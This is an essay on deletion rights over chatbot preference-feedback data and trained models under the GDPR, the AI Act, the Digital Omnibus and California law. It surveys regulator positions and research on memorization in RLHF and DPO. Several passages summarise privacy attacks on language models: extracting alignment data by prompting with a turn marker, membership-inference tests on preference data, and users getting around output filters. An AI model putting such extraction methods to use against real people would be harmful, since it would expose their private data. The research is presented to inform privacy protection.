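The GDPR has no safety exception to erasure, so a developer that wants to keep data for safety usually has to rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB sets out the test for this in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it adopted for public consultation in July. The guidelines don't cover an organization's own data, so they apply to feedback only by analogy, but the test comes from Article 6 and is the same for any data. The developer must have a legitimate interest and need the personal data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override that interest.

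Developers write down their reasoning in a legitimate interests assessment. Many of the largest have their European headquarters in Ireland, so their lead regulator is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, as it explains in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026).

Preventing a chatbot from becoming more harmful is a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show, because the developer has to consider whether something less intrusive would work. The EDPB guidelines include considering synthetic data before collecting personal data and, where feasible, replacing some or all of the real data with synthetic data afterwards. For replay, the obvious synthetic data is text from the model itself. The OLMo 2 results support using it, but poor public substitutes did enough harm that a developer can reasonably refuse to replace its records with whatever is available. A developer has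 a real argument for necessity only if it has tested good substitutes on its own model and found them worse.

The developer and the user will probably also disagree about what has to be necessary. The developer will point to the whole archive, and the user to their 40 rows out of a million. Article 6 supports the developer's approach because it concerns whether a type of processing is lawful in general, so it makes sense to consider the archive as a whole. Article 21 supports the user's approach because an objection concerns one person, with their own reasons, and the developer has to show why it must keep using that person's data. Safety is therefore a poor reason to refuse to delete the 40 rows, even though it is a fairly good reason to build the archive.

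The argument is stronger for rows that are hard to replace, as in the tenancy-law example, and for safety-flagged conversations, which the developer may need in order to detect further abuse.

A developer's best general reply is that objections add up. Each objection concerns a trivial share of the data, so the developer should lose every dispute, and it could end up deleting most of its comparisons in some language without any regulator having considered the total. Article 21 doesn't limit the number of objections, and the only obvious place for this argument is under "compelling legitimate grounds". If deletions began to have this effect in one language, the developer would do better to present evidence about that language than about safety in general.

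Weighing the interests also involves what people could expect. A user who clicks a rating button can expect the company to learn from it, but the landlord could not. Safeguards count as well, and the EDPB includes among them making it easier for people to exercise their rights and deleting or anonymizing data as soon as possible. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to grant objections readily, since removing the data of the few who ask strengthens their claim to keep using everyone else's.

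### Exceptions for research and legal duties

Once the user has a ground for erasure, the developer can refuse only under one of the five exceptions in Article 17(3). These cover freedom of expression; legal obligations and public tasks; public health; archiving, research or statistics; and legal claims. A developer is most likely to invoke the exceptions for research and legal obligations.

The research exception applies only if the purpose is scientific or historical research or statistics, and erasure is likely to make the work impossible or seriously impair it. A company's study of why models forget could meet the first condition, but routine training of a commercial chatbot looks much less like research. The European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, but a draft by the member states removed it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026),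 an analysis by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

Serious impairment is also difficult to show for one person's rows, even in the evaluation set, where the case for keeping records intact is strongest. Suppose a reward model agrees with people on 75% of 10,000 held-out comparisons, and all 40 of the user's rows are in that set. Deleting them would leave a score between 74.9% and 75.3%. The developer could also rescore last year's model on the remaining 9,960 comparisons, which would make the two years' scores comparable again.

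The exception for legal obligations applies only if a law actually requires the developer to keep the data. The obvious candidate is the EU's AI Act, which contains many record-keeping duties, but most of them require descriptions. Developers of general-purpose models must document the type and origin of their training data, how they obtained and selected it, the number of data points and their main characteristics. For models with systemic risk, the most capable class, they must also describe how they tested and aligned the model. These duties call for statements such as "One million comparisons by 50,000 users, collected over three years", which would still accurately describe the original training after the developer deleted 40 of the comparisons.

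The AI Act requires more for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but this describes the datasets and labeling procedures. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A log of a hiring chatbot's conversations could well contain personal data, and the developer might have to keep it for that period, but this doesn't entitle the developer to replay the log in training.

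Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can demand full access to the datasets behind a high-risk system where they need it, which gives a developer a reason to keep those datasets in order. But the Act sets no period for keeping them, and a right to inspect the data a company holds does not oblige the company to hold it forever. Developers of models with systemic risk must also track and report serious incidents. If one of the user's 40 conversations had led to such an incident, the developer could argue that it needs that conversation, though not the other 39. The duty to monitor high-risk products after they go on sale requires data about performance, but that data need not be comparisons by named people. The GDPR also remains in force alongside the Act.

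The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mostly in ways that don't affect this conclusion. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), the amendment covers AI literacy, conformity assessment, regulatory sandboxes and the duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the changes as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions. The most relevant change is that the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). A developer that cited these duties today to refuse a deletion request would be relying on an obligation it doesn't yet have.

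Regulators have seen organizations apply the exceptions too broadly. More than a dozen authorities in the EDPB study of erasure reported difficulties with the exceptions. Some organizations treated an exception as automatic without looking at the individual request. Others refused requests by citing legitimate interest, with no proper assessment or no record of one. A developer would make the same mistake if it answered every request with a standard paragraph about AI safety.

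### Answering the request

The developer has one month to respond, so the user should hear from it by April 1. If the request is complex, the developer can take up to two more months, as long as it tells the user within the first month. That would move the deadline to June 1, after the replay planned for May. To prevent training in the meantime, a user who has objected can also ask for restriction under Article 18. The developer may then store the rows but not train on them while it works out whether its grounds override the user's.

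If the request succeeds, the developer has to find every copy, including those in the replay store and the evaluation set. It must also tell any outside firm that received the data for annotation, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Deleting the account is not enough, though some organizations in the EDPB study closed people's accounts, kept the data in their internal systems and considered the request fulfilled.

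The EDPB is slightly more lenient about backups. It accepts that altering one may be unwise, because backups are meant to preserve data intact in case of an attack. The organization should then record the erasure request and apply it again if it ever restores the backup. A developer therefore has good reason to keep a short list of deleted row numbers. This leniency would be a weak justification for keeping a replay store, because the developer opens that store every time it trains.

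The EDPB adopted its coordinated review of erasure in February 2026. During 2025, 32 authorities contacted 7,943 organizations, and 764 answered. Nearly two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. The results are weak evidence about AI developers, since 431 of the replies came from public bodies and most of the organizations had not received an erasure request in two years. The findings on anonymization, however, bear directly on chatbots. Organizations commonly anonymize data instead of deleting it, and several authorities found that some do this badly, masking only part of a record or replacing a name with a code. The EDPB is clear that this does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

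That matters when chatbot companies disconnect conversations from an account but keep them. The user's row still contains the landlord's letter after the account number is removed, so under the EDPB's approach this is at most pseudonymization. The developer can't claim that it has deleted the data or that the GDPR no longer applies.

A developer may have a better defense in Article 11 of the GDPR. An organization that no longer needs to know who people are doesn't have to keep or collect identifying information just to answer their requests. If it can show that it is unable to identify the user, the right to erasure does not apply. This defense is stronger for a developer that separated stored feedback from user accounts years ago, to protect users from snooping employees, than for one that did so after receiving a deletion request.

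Under Article 11, the right to deletion applies again if the person supplies enough information to identify the data. The user from Lyon, who still has the landlord's letter, can send the developer a distinctive sentence from it. A computer can search a million rows for that sentence in seconds. The search would find the row about the deposit. It probably wouldn't find a row where the user asked for a pancake recipe, but that row may well be one that nobody could connect to the user anyway. Searching by content therefore works best for the rows that reveal the most about the user.

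### The Digital Omnibus

The rules on legitimate interest may soon change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI Act deadlines became law in July 2026, but the part on data protection is still under negotiation. In the Commission's version, a new Article 88c would recognize developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Developers would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests and, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, give people an unconditional right to object. This would help the user from Lyon, who needs a reason to object under Article 21.

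The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, changed their minds about this article. They opposed it in April 2026, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By June, Denmark was complaining in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that without Article 88c it was "difficult to see any real simplification in the area of artificial intelligence". By October the article was back as Article 88bis, and on October 21 the Council announced an agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

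According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agreed text would let developers process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, when they develop or operate an AI system. The balancing test would remain because it is part of that legal ground. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever the legal ground.

Sensitive data, such as information about health, would get a narrow exception. The exception would cover only incidental, residual traces in training data, and a developer that found any would have to delete them. If deletion was technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. Suppose the letter to the landlord mentioned that damp in the flat had worsened the user's asthma. The developer could always delete that row from the stored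 feedback, so the fallback should make no difference there, but it would matter for a model that had already learned from the row.

Sensitive details in chats may not be incidental, since people often tell chatbots about their health. Agence Europe reported in *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* that a draft from May would have excluded data collected through prompts from the exception. Cornelißen describes no such exclusion in the October text.

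The Council also wants a new Article 25a, under which pseudonymized data would not be personal data for a third party that can't identify the people in it. This exception would not cover disconnected conversations held by the developer, because the developer collected them itself and is not a third party. Companies that process data on someone else's behalf, as annotation firms often do, would also remain under the GDPR.

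The privacy organization noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, strongly opposes the Council's position. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the agreed text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The organization reads Article 88bis as automatically putting an AI company's interest first, even over people who were never its customers and for data that is decades old. It also considers the safeguards empty, because the duties in Articles 21 and 24 would apply even if the new article didn't mention them.

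The first of these criticisms depends on how courts would read the text. If Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives, a developer would still have to weigh its interest against the user's, though the regulator would know that the legislature wants AI training to be possible. On the second, noyb is right about users whose data is processed under legitimate interest, who can already object. A paid rater whose data is processed under a contract can't object, and would gain something if the right did apply on any legal ground. Compared with the Commission's proposal, however, users would lose something, because the right to object under Article 21 is conditional.

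Supporters of the new article emphasize legal certainty. Companies already train on personal data under legitimate interest, but a regulator or court could disagree years later. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the article as a gain because it removes legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe. The paper also identifies areas where users and developers want the same thing, such as reducing bias and representing more languages and cultures. This is a fair point about feedback, since a chatbot that nobody has rated in Latvian will probably serve Latvians worse. The Irish government, which led the Council talks, expects lower compliance costs and more innovation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

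Critics doubt that European companies would benefit much. noyb argues that most lack the data and capital to compete with American firms, which have been collecting Europeans' data for decades. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia disliked naming one technology in a law that had so far named none. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany's complaints included the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote was not a protest against the use of people's data for training.

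The Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for access to data. For paid raters, this less prominent change may matter as much as Article 88bis, because raters who can't find out which judgments a company has stored will struggle to get them deleted. A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the Commission's original proposal weakens workers' data rights, according to Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's series *Digitaler Omnibus*.

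None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt a position before it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission, and it expects to do so in February 2027. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June 2026 that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members then tabled more than 1,500 amendments. Ströbele Romero describes open disagreement between the two lawmakers in charge. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, of the center-right, wants "a genuine deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

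If the Council's text passed unchanged, the user from Lyon could still object, and the developer would still need compelling grounds to keep the 40 rows. The text would most affect people who never write to the developer, because the developer could keep and replay their comparisons with much less risk that a court would later rule it had no right to.

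## Does a deletion right reach the trained model?

If the developer grants the request from Lyon and deletes the 40 rows on April 1, the chatbot it trained on those rows in October will keep running. The user can demand a change to the chatbot only if its weights contain personal data about the user, because the GDPR covers only personal data. European regulators have disagreed about whether weights can contain personal data.

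### Hamburg: a model stores no personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) has taken the position most favorable to developers. Its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, argues that a language model stores no personal data, so nobody can demand access to data in the model or have it corrected or erased.

Software splits text into tokens and turns them into numbers, and training then adjusts billions of parameters that describe which tokens tend to follow which. In the paper's example, the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model has no entry for Mia Müller, only a tendency to put "ller" after "Mü" in some contexts. In the cases the EU's Court of Justice had decided, personal data pointed to a person, such as an IP address, a vehicle identification number or an examiner's comments. HmbBfDI concludes that neither a fragment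 of a word nor a statistical relationship between fragments points to a person.

This argument proves too much, because it would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores a name only as a series of codes for single letters, none of which refers to anyone. The test should be whether somebody can get the name back out. HmbBfDI argues more convincingly that extracting training data takes expertise and time, and that an attacker usually needs the original data to tell a real record from an invented one. A court might consider that effort disproportionate, and German law might even prohibit the extraction. This is reasonable for a stranger attacking a closed chatbot, but less so for the developer, which has the model, the expertise and, until it deletes them, the records.

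Even in Hamburg, people keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. If a chatbot repeats someone's address, that person can demand erasure with regard to that output. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view of models in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

### The EDPB: it depends on what people can get out

Ireland's regulator had asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always, or never, personal data itself. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which came five months after the Hamburg paper, rejected any general answer. It said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. This undercuts the argument from tokens. National authorities are supposed to take the utmost account of the opinion, so HmbBfDI's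 blanket rule is now hard to defend.

A model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to produce data about the people it learned from, as with a voice generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings. For any other model to be anonymous, the EDPB requires an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical inference. The likelihood that somebody could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. The assessment covers every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

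This test is strict, because the likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the training data. A model that could reproduce just 0.1% of a million comparisons would reproduce 1,000 rows, and one landlord's address among them could bring the model under the GDPR. The developer also has to show that the model is anonymous, and if a regulator can't confirm this from the documentation, it can find a breach on that basis alone. Passing an attack test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test. But the opinion does allow for context, so a regulator may be less strict with an internal model that only employees can use than with one that anybody can download.

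The EDPB also considered models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training should not affect its later use. If it retains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training affects later use. The user from Lyon has a weaker complaint, since the training in October was lawful at the time. But if the model still contains their data, running it counts as processing that data, so the developer needs a legal ground to run it after March 1, just as it does to store the rows.

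### The CNIL: when to retrain and when to filter

The French regulator, the CNIL, has given the fullest guidance on what a developer should do. It first published its guidance on individual rights in February 2025, according to the National Law Review's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on AI and GDP* (2025), and dates the current version January 2026. Following the EDPB, the CNIL holds that people have rights over both the training data and any model that isn't anonymous.

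A right over the model doesn't always lead to retraining. Under the CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), what a developer must do depends on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its disclosure could do, weighed against the cost and difficulty of changing the model. A developer may in principle refuse a public figure who wants to be removed from a large language model trained on public sources, because retraining would be extremely expensive. But if a model for insurers, trained on real claims, reveals how much one claimant received, its developer must in principle offer that person a solution.

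The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy and lets developers do it periodically, so that one run handles many requests. If the next run would come after the one-month deadline and its two-month extension, the developer can filter the model's output in the meantime. If retraining is permanently disproportionate, a filter may be enough, provided the developer shows that it works and that users can't get around it. The CNIL prefers general filters that detect and mask personal data over a blacklist of people who objected, because a gap in the output could reveal who is on the list. It also warns that, as techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

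In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) contrast the CNIL's position with that of the legal scholars Juliussen and colleagues, who don't accept cost as an excuse. They argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee. With a separate run for every request, 1,000 withdrawals a year would require almost three runs a day, so periodic retraining is the most anyone could realistically demand. Grasshoff and colleagues are right, though, that a filter removes nothing from the model and that people have found ways around such filters.

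The CNIL's example of the public figure is a poor guide to feedback data, because preference training comes at the end and costs far less than training a model from scratch. A developer that kept a copy of the model from just before that stage could repeat only that stage, without the person's 40 comparisons, so it would have a weaker excuse for not retraining. But it would need the other 999,960 comparisons, so a developer that keeps its archive can remove one person's influence more easily than one that has deleted everything. The CNIL doesn't require developers to keep training data for this purpose.

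The developer also has to find out whether the model contains anything about the person. The CNIL accepts that developers generally can't identify everything a model has memorized about someone, and that Article 11 may excuse those who can show this. People can help by supplying prompts that bring out their data. Grasshoff and colleagues see a potential "dangerous loophole" here, with good reason, since the landlord doesn't know which prompt to try. A developer that still has the row is much better placed to check, because it can give the model the first half and see whether it completes the second before deleting the row.

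### How much preference data do models memorize?

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, ran much the same test at each stage of training. They used Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to complete code. Their data was 6,554 Python examples that a larger Gemini model had generated. They made up 100 file paths that looked personal, such as one containing the name Megan Collins, and inserted each into about 15 examples, 1,489 in total, where they labeled it as the preferred completion.

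Code is repetitive, and a good model can often guess the next line of a program it has never seen. Pappu and colleagues therefore compared each model with a control model that had not trained on the examples. They counted an example as memorized only if the model's completion differed from the original by at most 10%, measured in edited characters, and the control model's completion differed by more. They also excluded very short targets and targets that a model could copy from the prompt. These checks address one of HmbBfDI's doubts, that a model's output may match its training data by coincidence.

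| How the examples entered training | Ordinary code memorized | Personal-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the text | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Training through a reward model leaked far less than fine-tuning on the same text. Direct preference learning memorized ordinary code about as often as fine-tuning did, but it rarely reproduced the personal-looking file paths, the closest thing in the experiment to the landlord's address. The comparison is imperfect because Pappu and colleagues used identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO, and ran it on different models.

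In a separate test of the reinforcement learning prompts, the model had memorized fewer than 0.5% of them, even after 70 passes through the data. With the much larger Gemini Pro model and other datasets, the figure was somewhat higher but stayed below 1%.

Text that a model learned earlier is harder to remove. Fine-tuning made the model memorize 319 of the ordinary examples, and after reinforcement learning on other data it still reproduced 43–47% of them. (The abstract's claim that most remain memorized is a slight overstatement.) For the personal-looking paths, the result depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in 54.8% of completions, a figure that didn't change after reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty but fell to 12.6% with the weakest. A penalty that protects good behavior can therefore also protect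 memorized text.

### Why a reward model passes on scores and not text

RLHF leaks so little mainly because the reward model returns only one number for each reply, and it can only score text that the language model has already written. Suppose the landlord's name and address are 20 tokens long, and the language model has a one in ten chance of guessing each token. It would write the whole string by luck once in $10^{20}$ replies, so training would almost never reinforce it. Fine-tuning and DPO train the language model on the tokens directly, so it doesn't have to guess them first.

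In Pappu and colleagues' experiment, comments made up 40–50% of the lines in the ordinary examples, all of which had a positive label. When the drift penalty was weak, training accidentally produced a language model that answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. The reward model had probably learned to give comments high scores, and it passed that pattern on to the language model without the text of any comment.

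The landlord's letter can still affect the language model's training through the prompt. If the model copies the landlord's name from the letter into its reply and the reply scores well, reinforcement learning makes the name's tokens more probable.

Near-exact matching may also miss much of the training data a model can reproduce. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted released models with only the marker that opens a user's turn. Developers introduce this marker late in training, so the models tended to produce text like the examples they had seen at that stage. The researchers generated a million samples from OLMo 2 13B and searched its 939,000 supervised examples for the closest match in meaning to each sample. By a conservative estimate, string matching would have missed at least nine tenths of what they could extract. In one case, the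 model reproduced a math problem with the same question, answer and working, but different incorrect answer choices. The two texts scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity of meaning but only 0.699 for matching characters.

Similarity of meaning is the right measure for a company worried about competitors copying its data, but it overstates the privacy risk. A letter about a withheld deposit reveals nothing about the real landlord if the name and address are different. The study also leaves out OLMo 2's 378,000 preference comparisons. Barbero and colleagues found that models also recite data from reinforcement learning, but the model they tested for this was a reasoning model trained without human preferences. Their attack doesn't directly work on closed chatbots, because users can't control the markers.

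### Can anyone tell whose comparisons a model learned from?

A model that never recites a record may still reveal that the record was in its training data. Testing for this is called membership inference. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, a study first released in 2024, developed a test for preference data. It takes a prompt with its chosen and rejected replies and calculates

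$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi(\text{chosen} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chosen} \mid x)} - \frac{\pi(\text{rejected} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{rejected} \mid x)}$$

A high value means training has moved the model toward the chosen reply and away from the rejected one, which suggests the model trained on that comparison. The test's score is how often it ranks a comparison the model trained on above one it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

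For Mistral-7B trained on pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question sites, the test scored 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after RLHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. Feng and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, which is more likely with DPO because it trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model in between. The PPO model's replies also earned higher rewards, so the extra privacy didn't lower quality.

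On an easier task, writing positive film reviews, the test barely worked even on DPO models, scoring 0.56 for Mistral-7B and 0.50 for a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. Mistral could already distinguish good replies from bad ones after a fifth of a pass through the data, so it had little need to memorize individual examples. Unusual comparisons, such as those on tenancy law, are therefore probably easier to detect than a preference for cheerful text.

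The attacker needs the prompt, both replies and access to the probabilities of a comparable model from before preference training. This doesn't have to be the exact starting model. Using a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model as the reference for a larger OpenLLaMA model only lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.88. But almost nobody except the user and the developer has the conversation about the landlord. Once the developer deletes the rows, it can no longer run the test itself, so deletion makes the model harder to attack even though its weights don't change.

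The near-chance results for PPO may partly reflect weak attacks. *Leaky Students* (2026) examined models that learn from a teacher's guidance on their own samples, without reference answers in their training input. Tests based on the reference answers missed membership signals that appeared when the models generated new text. The study covered distillation rather than RLHF, and a teacher may pass on more information than a single score does. The result is therefore a reason to test RLHF further, but it isn't evidence that RLHF leaks membership information.

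A developer could try to train a model to value privacy, as Yang, Liu and Li did in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (August 2026). They took 1,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness and added between 269 and 1,076 synthetic ones. In each synthetic comparison, the chosen reply withheld an invented identifier and the rejected reply disclosed it. However, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on a version of Feng and colleagues' test fell from 0.80 to around 0.6.

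Most of this gain disappears when the original comparisons are scored separately. With the largest number of added examples, the score fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 for helpfulness comparisons and rose from 0.80 to 0.81 for harmlessness comparisons. The overall score fell partly because the test set included the synthetic comparisons, which were hard to detect. Smaller additions did reduce the scores for the original comparisons, to 0.66 and 0.68 at best, but these results come from only three runs with small test sets.

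Yang and colleagues also found that the model became much less likely to produce the invented identifiers. However, the model without privacy examples had never seen those identifiers, so the drop does not measure forgetting. The result shows that DPO can teach a model to avoid particular strings, but this is more like filtering outputs than protecting the people whose comparisons are in the data. The added examples also reduced a smaller model's accuracy on harmlessness comparisons from 46% to 43%, though the larger model showed no consistent decline.

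### Reproducing a text and following a vote

A comparison can affect a model through its text and through the user's choice between the two replies. The mathematics of DPO separates these effects. Let $\Delta$ be the difference inside the DPO loss, with reply $A$ in the chosen position and reply $B$ in the rejected position.

The gradient of the loss is $-\sigma(-\Delta)\nabla\Delta$ if the user chose $A$ and $\sigma(\Delta)\nabla\Delta$ if the user chose $B$. The direction $\nabla\Delta$ depends only on the prompt and the drafts, and the vote determines which way along that line the weights move. At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero, so the two votes produce steps of equal size in opposite directions. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to hide votes by adding randomness along that line. It treats the vote as private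 and the text as harmless, because the text is often public or written by a model. That assumption fits a paid rater's work well, but not a user's private conversation about their landlord.

Data protection law is concerned with information that someone can get back out of a model. If the chatbot reproduces the landlord's address, the EDPB's test clearly applies. If the user's 40 votes made the chatbot slightly more likely to include caveats, the test is only whether anyone could learn something about the user from that. Usually nobody could, because thousands of other people influenced the model in the same way. A person whose only objection is to having helped build the chatbot can stop future use of their records, but has no claim over an anonymous model already trained on them.

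A vote matters legally when someone can infer it. Jiang and colleagues note that a preference between replies to a politically charged prompt can expose a person's beliefs. An attacker who had both replies and knew who rated them could use a test like Feng and colleagues' to guess which one the person preferred. The guess would be most reliable when few other people had rated anything similar.

### The reward model, the RLHF model and the DPO model

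Under the HmbBfDI's approach, the user has no claim against the weights of any of these models, but under the approach of the EDPB and the CNIL, whether the user has a claim may depend on the model.

The reward model has the best chance of counting as anonymous, because it normally outputs a number and stays inside the company. But its scores can still confirm a guess. In Pappu and colleagues' experiment, reward models trained on the personal-looking paths clearly separated preferred from rejected completions, while one not trained on them scored both groups much alike. An employee with the two drafts to the landlord might be able to work out from the scores which one the user picked. Deleting the stored comparisons makes this much harder, so a developer that wants to keep its reward model has a good reason to delete them.

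A chatbot trained with RLHF probably contains some personal data, though mostly from other sources. The CNIL considers this generally true of large language models that learned from public sources and can provide information about people, especially public figures. That brings the chatbot under the GDPR, but it doesn't give the user from Lyon anything to erase. On the available evidence, comparisons that reached the model only through a reward model leave almost no text in it. Memorization is a greater risk if the developer also fine-tuned the model on the chosen replies or on better replies that reviewers wrote.

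Anonymity is hardest to argue for a DPO model. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists fine-tuning on personal data, rare records and training without formal privacy guarantees among the warning signs that call for attack tests. A developer that publishes both the DPO model and the model it was trained from also gives attackers most of what they need for membership inference. If a test extracts the landlord's address, the CNIL's balance favors the landlord, since the harm is real and the last stage of training costs comparatively little to repeat. A filter could block the address until the developer repeats that stage.

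A DPO model would be a harder case for regulators if it revealed only that a comparison was in its training data. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks that a developer should consider. HmbBfDI objects that such attacks show only that a record was probably used, not that the model stores it. Context should matter, because having rated a general chatbot reveals very little about a person, but having rated one for people with a particular illness could reveal a diagnosis. Filtering out names or addresses wouldn't prevent that, because the information isn't in any single reply.

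Even a successful claim may not reach later versions of the model. A May update that starts from the January model inherits whatever that model memorized, even if the update's own training data omits the 40 rows. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a request against one model affects all its successors, and that other companies may have built models from it without the original developer knowing. The CNIL wants developers to pass on corrected versions, by contract if necessary, and to encourage recipients to delete earlier ones. If strangers have already downloaded the weights, the developer may only be able to encourage them to do this.

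## Deletion and retention rules in the United States and other countries

In Europe, a claim against a trained model depends on what personal data someone could extract from it. The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models because of how they handled people's data, regardless of what the models contained. Individual rights come from state law, and California's is the most relevant here because it explicitly mentions AI systems.

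### California's right to delete

Suppose the user with 40 comparisons lives in Fresno instead of Lyon. Section 1798.105 of California's Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), lets them ask a business to delete any personal information it "has collected from the consumer" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 5. Consumers’ Right to Delete Personal Information*). They don't need a reason. The business must delete the information from its records and notify its service providers. It has 45 days, or 90 with an extension.

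The words "from the consumer" determine who has this right. The user typed the prompts and clicked the ratings, so the developer collected both from the user. A paid rater in California has the same right, because the act has fully covered workers' data since 2023. The landlord has no right to deletion, because the letter came from the tenant.

California's regulations also define deletion more loosely. A business can deidentify the information instead of erasing it, provided nobody could reasonably link what remains to a particular person. Removing the account number from the row with the landlord's letter wouldn't meet that standard, but removing it from a request for a pancake recipe might. As in Europe, a business can leave backups alone until it next restores or uses them, which doesn't help a developer with a replay store.

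The exceptions are broader than Europe's. A business may keep information that it reasonably needs to fix errors that impair a product's existing functions. A developer could argue that forgetting is such an error and that replay fixes it. But the developer would still have to reasonably need this user's information, and 40 rows in a million are very unlikely to make a difference.

The exception for internal uses that match the consumer's expectations is a bigger threat to the user. Somebody who clicks thumbs down expects the company to learn from it. The developer would say that the user's expectation when giving the feedback is the one that counts. The user would reply that nobody expects a company to keep using data they have asked it to delete. The text somewhat supports the developer, because it refers to the context in which the person provided the information. If a court agreed with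 the developer, the exception could cover most stored ratings.

A separate exception for security and integrity covers safety-flagged conversations. The research exception requires the person's informed consent, which rules it out for routine training. A business that relies on any exception may use the information only for that exception's purpose, so a developer that keeps a chat to catch an abuser can't use the same exception to put it in the replay store.

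California law doesn't give users a separate right to stop a company from training its own models on their chats. The CCPA's opt-out covers selling data and sharing it for targeted advertising. A user who wants to keep their chat history but stop the company from training on it has to rely on the developer's settings.

### Personal information inside an AI system

A duty to delete information from "records" is much easier to apply to a table than to model weights. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024) addressed this by amending the CCPA's definition of personal information. The amended definition, in effect since January 1, 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in various formats, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" (Willkie, 2024).

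The California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed an earlier, broader version of the bill, which listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" as a format. The wording about output had replaced that phrase by July 3, 2024, according to a memo from the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2024). Because reward models output only scores, the change probably excludes them from the law. The law clearly covers a chatbot that can recite the user's own address from one of the 40 conversations.

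The technology industry asked the governor to veto the bill. CCIA (2024), a trade association, called the wording on AI "inaccurate and misleading" and predicted that it would confuse businesses and consumers. The worry about confusion was reasonable, because the amendment establishes where personal information can exist but doesn't specify whether a developer must retrain the model, try machine unlearning or filter the output. Because the text refers to AI systems and not to weights, a developer could argue that a chatbot with a reliable filter is no longer capable of outputting the address, even though the weights still contain it. A user could answer that a system is "capable" of outputting anything a determined attacker can extract from it. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data*, published in April 2026, concludes that it remains unclear how deletion rights apply to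 a model's internal parameters.

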